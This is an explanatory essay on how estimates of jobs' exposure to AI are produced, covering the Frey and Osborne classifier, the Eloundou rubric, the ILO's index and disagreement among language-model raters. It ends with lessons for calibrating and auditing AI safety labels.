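The best model was only 7 percentage points better than giving every activity the average score, and two others did worse than the average score. This result can't be compared directly with the AUC of 0.894, because a model can rank activities fairly well and still miss many labels by more than half a point. But it is much less impressive, and it comes from seeds more like the activities the model had to score. Duckworth and colleagues consider the average score uninformative, and they take its good performance as a sign of how hard subjective labels are to model.

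The study also covers activities that waiters do. Experts gave the lowest possible score, 1.0, to collecting dirty dishes, arranging tables and dealing with customers' complaints. The model gave these activities 2.49, 2.47 and 2.31. Taken alone, the higher scores might suggest that the experts had again missed some possibilities for automation.

But the model also lowered high labels. Experts gave processing customers' bills a 4.0. The model gave it 2.55, close to the average of 2.65 over all activities, even though machines already do this work, as Duckworth and colleagues point out. A model with limited information pulls extreme labels towards the average whether or not the experts were right, so its higher scores for restaurant work are weak evidence that the experts were wrong. The classifier in the 2013 study, by contrast, moved waiters past the middle to the opposite extreme.

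The result for dexterity was puzzling again. With the other features held constant, activities that required more finger or manual dexterity scored slightly higher. These labels came from a new group of experts, so the 2013 labels are probably not the only cause of the contradiction that Coelli and Borland found. Sewing and cutting fabric were among the highest-scoring activities, which fits the suspicion that O*NET's dexterity ratings reflect repetitive handwork as much as the irregular handwork that is hard for robots.

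### Whether the classifier was necessary

A classifier can be useful for this kind of estimate when there are millions of cases and fresh expert labels to check it, so some critics go too far when they reject machine learning here as a general rule because it isn't robust enough. But there were only 702 occupations. The experts could have labelled all of them with about ten times as many judgments as the seeds took, and marked the ones they were unsure about.

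A random sample would have been cheaper still. Suppose Frey and Osborne had drawn 70 occupations at random, giving each a chance of selection proportional to the number of people it employs. If the experts had called 47 percent of these automatable, the standard error would have been

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 70) = 0.06

or 6 percentage points, for a range of roughly 35 to 59 percent. That range is wide, but it would have required no features, classifier or cut-off, and it would have covered clear and unclear occupations alike. It would still have depended on the experts' judgment, and Walsh's survey suggests that another group might have given a different answer.

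The experts would also have had to admit they were unsure about some occupations. If they had been unsure about 14 of the 70, the share of automatable jobs in the sample would have been uncertain by 20 percentage points, even before sampling error. Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt confident about, which left this uncertainty out of the seed labels, and the classifier could not recover it.

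## Later job estimates labelled by language models

Researchers who estimate which jobs AI could affect now mostly use a language model instead of a trained classifier like the one in the study behind the 47 percent estimate. A language model can work from a written question alone, so researchers can have it rate thousands of separate tasks and use human ratings only to check it. The newer studies mostly estimate how far AI could speed up or take over single tasks rather than whether a machine could do a whole job, so their results don't update the 47 percent figure.

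### The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues

The most widely used question comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024). The rater decides whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality, and puts the task in one of four classes. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, the vast majority of recent headline studies rely on the scores GPT-4 gave with this rubric.

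| Class | Could AI halve the time? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No | 0 |
| E1 | Yes, with a language model alone | 1 |
| E2 | Yes, but only with additional software | 0.5 |
| E3 | Yes, but only if the AI can also handle images | 0.5 |

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, with two in E1, five in E2 and three in E0, it scores (2 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. The half credit for E2 and E3 is a convention. The same occupation would score 0.70 if those tasks got full credit and 0.20 if they got none.

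Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) report in *Nine Raters, One Index* that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 66 percent of 2,087 work activities. That figure includes agreement by chance. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that GPT-4 put 13.5 percent of tasks in E1 and 41.4 percent in E2 or E3. If people used the three scores in the same proportions, chance would produce 39 percent agreement, and kappa would be about 0.44. Eloundou and colleagues noted that small changes to the prompt altered GPT-4's ratings.

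### The International Labour Organization's index

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, gave people a larger part. For its 2025 index, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, extended human ratings in five steps:

1. Three language models scored all 29,753 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. The scores differed enough that the researchers found it hard to say which model to follow.
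2. They surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland about 2,861 of these tasks. Each worker rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, from 0 (AI can't automate it) to 100 (AI can fully automate it). This gave 52,558 usable ratings, or about 18 per task.
3. Labour-market specialists reviewed 608 of the 2,861 tasks. They saw the workers' average score for each task and could keep it or change it.
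4. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 received both scores for each of the 608 tasks and proposed a final one. They then proposed scores for the other 2,253 tasks, using similar reviewed tasks as a guide.
5. To score a new task, a language model received the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tasks as examples, along with the 30 most similar to the new one. The researchers used this method first on the ILO's international list of occupations and then on all 29,753 Polish tasks.

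The specialists corrected some clear mistakes. Workers gave welding an average score of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, although generative AI produces text and images and can't weld. The specialists lowered this to 0.05, and the models kept that score. But the specialists reviewed only 2 percent of the tasks that received a score. The workers' ratings also reflect limited expertise. For 91.5 percent of the tasks, the workers didn't report doing anything similar in their own jobs, and half of the workers had never used generative AI.

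In one of three checks of the extension, Gmyrek and colleagues held back a fifth of the 2,861 tasks and compared the model's predictions with the adjusted scores. The average error was 0.049 for tasks the specialists had reviewed and 0.068 for the others. These errors are small relative to the spread of the scores, since the published correlations imply that a typical score lies up to 0.16 from the average. But the adjusted scores were partly based on GPT-4o's output, so the check partly measured a model's consistency with itself.

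The co-authors also re-examined 364 tasks in the international list whose scores had changed by more than a quarter since the ILO's 2023 index. They voted on which score was better and discussed the 64 tasks on which they still disagreed until they reached a consensus. People did check these scores, but they saw both scores as they did so, and they did not review tasks on which both indices were wrong by the same amount.

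Finally, they compared occupation scores based on the Polish tasks with scores based on the international ones. The correlation was 0.92, which they call exceptional stability. This shows that the method gives consistent results with the two task lists, but any mistake in the reference scores would affect both sets of results. They concede that one might still question the scores themselves. None of the three checks used new ratings from experts who hadn't seen an earlier score.

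The human ratings seem to have improved the index. In 2023, when the ILO relied on GPT-4 alone, tasks such as taking meeting notes received exposure scores as high as 0.9. Gmyrek and colleagues now call those scores overly optimistic, because people still do much of that work. Under the new index, a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in the most exposed group.

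### The same rubric with different models

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested how much the choice of model affects exposure scores. Three frontier models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, scored the same US tasks using the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference, and agreement on a task's class was as low as 57 percent.

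Ratings of single occupations could change even more. GPT-4 had rated economists 10 percent exposed, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent. Some of the increase may reflect real progress in AI, because newer models have more information about what AI can do. But according to the Financial Times, Claude also rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low. The rubric doesn't specify how far a chatbot can help someone supervise people, so each model made its own judgment, as models do when a safety policy is vague.

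The choice of model also affected conclusions about employment. When Yin and colleagues compared US counties, one model's scores linked exposure to a statistically significant loss of jobs, while another's linked it to a small gain that could easily be due to chance. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin writes that the conclusions reversed. This slightly overstates the difference, because the second result is also compatible with no effect or a small loss. But a researcher who used only one model could not have known that the finding depended on that choice.

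### Nine models and 1,100 ratings

Henseke and colleagues examined the disagreement in more detail by having nine models rate all 1,100 combinations of 44 work activities and 25 occupational groups. Their version of the rubric uses a time saving of 25 percent instead of half, and the models give a probability for each class. They then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs.

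The models ranked tasks by exposure in a similar order. Rank correlations between pairs of models ran from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model.

The cut-off causes most of this contrast. Average exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. Suppose two models' job scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.08, one centred on 0.29 and the other on 0.46. The first model puts 0.4 percent of jobs above 0.5 and the second puts 31 percent there, even if both rank the jobs in the same order. The time-saving threshold in the question has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from 25 to 50 percent, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the order of the tasks hardly changed.

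Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin as finding that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". This is hard to reconcile with a later paper by Ogut and Yin (2026), *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, which found that occupation scores from the same four models mostly reflect one common factor. The published figures imply correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between models. The evidence that rankings are fairly stable across models therefore seems stronger, at least for whole occupations.

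Henseke and colleagues also measured how stable the ranking is when one part of the procedure changes. A value of 1 means the ranking stays the same.

| What changes | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.96 |
| Nothing but chance (GPT-4o) | 0.89 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Company | 0.76 |
| Version of the model, within Google | 0.75 |

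Running one model several times would give a researcher far too much confidence in its ranking. Replacing a Google model with another Google version changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model.

### The error that all models share

To explain what a panel of models can and can't correct, Henseke and colleagues split each rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + error common to all models + error of one model + noise

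The third part is one model's consistent bias, which other models from the same company may share. The noise includes chance variation between runs. Averaging over many models reduces both the bias and the noise, and with nine models the reliability of the average rises from 0.75 to 0.96.

The common error doesn't shrink, because every rating contains the same amount of it. It also disappears from any comparison between models. Subtracting model B's rating of a task from model A's leaves

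A − B = (A's own error − B's own error) + (A's noise − B's noise)

and the true exposure and the common error have both cancelled out. Suppose three models give a task 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The true value could be 0.45 with no common error, or 0.30 with a common error of 0.15. Both produce exactly the same ratings, and a hundred more models would only pin down the average of 0.45 more precisely. Henseke and colleagues therefore warn that the 0.96 covers only the errors that differ between models.

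Ogut and Yin found the same limit in a different way, using simulations. They gave several measures of exposure the same distortion. Their test for distortion detected almost none, because it can detect only differences between the measures.

The models quite likely share an error, because they were probably all trained on the same articles about which jobs AI will change, and their scores may reflect a popular belief rather than the task itself. It is mildly reassuring that the nine models' scores correlate about equally with the human ratings (0.758) and the GPT-4 ratings (0.753) that Eloundou and colleagues published. If language models shared a large error that people don't make, the correlation with the GPT-4 ratings should be higher. But the human raters may well have absorbed the same popular beliefs.

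### Testing the scores against real use

To find an error shared across the panel, researchers need outside evidence, and some have turned to records of how people use AI. Mouchel and colleagues had seven open models rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation, with or without extra context such as news articles and details about the workplace. They then compared an uncalibrated score, which is a plain average of the ratings, with a calibrated score, which weights the models so that the result comes as close as possible to observed use of Anthropic's Claude.

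The AUC in this table is the chance that a task for which people use Claude scores higher than one for which they don't. The last column gives the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Scores | AUC | Workers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from Eloundou and colleagues | 0.766 | 36.2 million |
| Seven models, no context, uncalibrated | 0.813 | 69.0 million |
| Seven models, no context, calibrated | 0.821 | 49.9 million |
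| Seven models, with context, uncalibrated | 0.797 | 39.0 million |
| Seven models, with context, calibrated | 0.791 | 30.1 million |

Calibration hardly changed how well the scores ranked tasks, but it removed between 9 and 19 million workers from the exposed group. The drop was largely a side effect of the method. Only 7.6 percent of tasks had any recorded use, so the model with the lowest scores fit best and received half the total weight. AI may still be able to speed up a task with no recorded use, but the calibration partly treats the lack of use as evidence that it can't.

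The half credit for E2 and E3 mattered even more. Under GPT-4's scores, 5.5 million workers are above 0.5 if these classes get no credit, and 74.1 million are if they get full credit. For the calibrated scores with context, the range is 8.6 to 45.0 million. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the choice is about how much weight to give today to software that doesn't exist yet.

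Records of use are also a flawed standard. Anthropic's measure counts a task as used only if GPT-4 had scored it at least 0.5, so GPT-4's scores helped define the standard used to test them. Among tasks that passed this filter, GPT-4's AUC was 0.543, close to guessing, while the seven-model scores reached 0.642 to 0.670. Claude users also aren't typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4 percent of US employment.

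Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by using a representative US survey. They found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in use between occupations and tasks. Even so, people may leave a capable tool unused because of its cost, their employer's rules or habit. Data on use is therefore helpful evidence about exposure, but it can't replace a correct label.

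### Whether the scores measure AI at all

Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the best-known scores mostly capture how cognitive a job is. Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.83 with one of manual ability. Higher exposure went with higher wages, but with lower wages once Rai controlled for cognitive content. A score that Michael Webb built from the text of AI patents didn't have this problem, though nobody has shown that it measures exposure correctly either.

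The correlation alone doesn't prove an error, because language models work with text and should be more useful to an analyst than to a roofer. The more serious problem is that a study may attribute changes in desk jobs to AI when they had other causes. When Henseke and colleagues looked at British job adverts after 2022, they found that adverts fell in more exposed occupations using any of the nine models' scores. After they accounted for how easily each occupation can be done from home, they found a significant increase using seven models' scores and a small decrease using the other two.

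GPT-4's AUC of 0.543 also partly supports Rai. The scores separated physical tasks from desk work fairly well but barely predicted which of the more promising tasks people use Claude for. They do contain some information beyond the distinction between physical and desk work, because exposure still predicted which British workers reported using AI after Henseke and colleagues accounted for their use of other digital tools, although the relation was about a third weaker.

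### Lessons for safety labels

Rankings have also been steadier than levels in research unrelated to jobs. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), three AI judges and a human annotator scored 73 claims by three AI research tools on a scale from 1 to 5. All four put the tools in the same order, but for the lowest-scoring tool, the annotator's average was 1.96 and the judges' averages ranged from 1.71 to 2.88. AI labels are therefore probably more reliable for identifying the safest of several chatbots than for estimating how often each does harm.

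A safety team can use this by sending reviewers the 1,000 conversations with the highest risk scores instead of all those above 0.5. A labeller that scores everything 0.1 higher would select the same 1,000. But ranking doesn't help estimate the harm rate, because the top 1 percent always contains 1 percent of conversations, however many are harmful. Henseke and colleagues could convert their scores to ranks because they only compared jobs with one another. A developer who blocks messages or reports to a regulator needs a cut-off, and should reset it using expert labels whenever the model changes.

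Developers should also report results from several labelling models, as Yin and colleagues recommend for job estimates, and should include different versions of the same model. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the scores that two current models from different companies gave public-sector roles. The correlation between an older and a newer version of the same model was lower, at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova. If one labelling model gives an estimated harm rate of 0.5 percent and another gives 2 percent, readers should see both figures. The true rate could still fall outside that range if the models share an error, so the range shouldn't be treated as a margin of error.

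A more specific rubric may reduce the disagreement. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, first asked models whether a task needs a physical body, then asked for eight separate scores, such as how easily someone can verify the result. Their main model's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of two other models, and the three models' average scores were close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Some of this agreement came from the roughly 44 percent of tasks that scored zero because they were physical.

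Rankings may be less steady for safety labels than for job estimates. All nine of Henseke and colleagues' models ranked physical strength and stamina last among the 44 activities, and obvious contrasts like this raise a rank correlation. Safety labellers will agree just as easily that a cake recipe is less dangerous than a bomb recipe, but most difficult decisions concern requests that are much more alike. Job studies also average many tasks into one occupation score, which cancels some of the noise, while a safety system usually acts on a single message. For single tasks, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's correlations were only 0.87 to 0.90.

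In one respect, safety labels are easier to check than estimates of a job's exposure to AI. A safety label only has to match the experts' own careful judgment, so an audit with fresh expert labels can estimate the error that the models share. Nobody can observe exposure directly, so even a panel of experts can be wrong about what AI could do for an accountant.
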